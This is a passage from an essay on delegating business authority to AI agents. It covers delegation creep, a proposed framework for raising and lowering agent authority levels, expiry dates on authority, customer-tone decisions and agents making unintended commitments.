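Others worry that authority is easier to give than to take back. Bara argues that organizations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more. If an agent pays every invoice for two years, the clerks who knew how to do it may have left, and the company can't withdraw the agent's authority without missing payments. Intentions to delegate may also grow without a matching rise in trust. In Chiatti and colleagues' study, after accounting for trust, the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by 22% with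 each task, so they were about three times as high by the seventh task as at the first. The cause could be familiarity or fatigue, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory.

The first objection is stronger for frequent, small actions and the second for work that people could forget how to do. A company can respond to both by dropping approvals that catch little and making the agent's remaining authority easy to withdraw. Under Bara's proposed framework, an AI system would need three to eight successful work cycles to move up a level, depending on the level, but would move down immediately after a critical error. Any team member could trigger the move down. Staff would also occasionally do some of the work without AI to keep their skills. Nobody has tested the framework in the field, and Bara expects some teams to ignore it when they are busy.

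An expiry date on the agent's authority would also help. If its authority to pay invoices ends every six months, or whenever the provider changes the model, someone has to decide whether to renew it. Otherwise it would continue just because nobody questioned it.

### Tone and commitment

Even with every safeguard in place, people still have some decisions to make. Suppose a customer of ten years asks to pay three weeks late because business is bad. Software can calculate what the delay costs and draft a reply in any tone. But if nobody has decided whether the company wants to be generous to customers in trouble, or how firmly to mention the next deadline, the software can't look up the answer.

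A manager can decide in advance, for example by allowing 30 extra days for anyone who has been a customer for at least five years. The agent can then reply without asking. But the manager still has to use judgement when setting the rule, and customers will keep making requests that no rule anticipated.

Commitments are partly easier to handle, because a company can authorize an agent to agree to orders of up to $1,000, as it might with a junior buyer. It is harder to keep the agent from committing the company without recognizing it. One supplier may read "We look forward to working with you next year" as a pleasantry, while another may read it as a promise. The $1,000 limit doesn't prevent this, because it can be applied only to statements that someone has identified as commitments.

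Pochampally and colleagues suggest that software could infer an agent's limits from what a user has approved and stopped. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. For example, an employee who rejects a reply as too cold may want a warmer tone for every customer, or only for this one because their business is failing.
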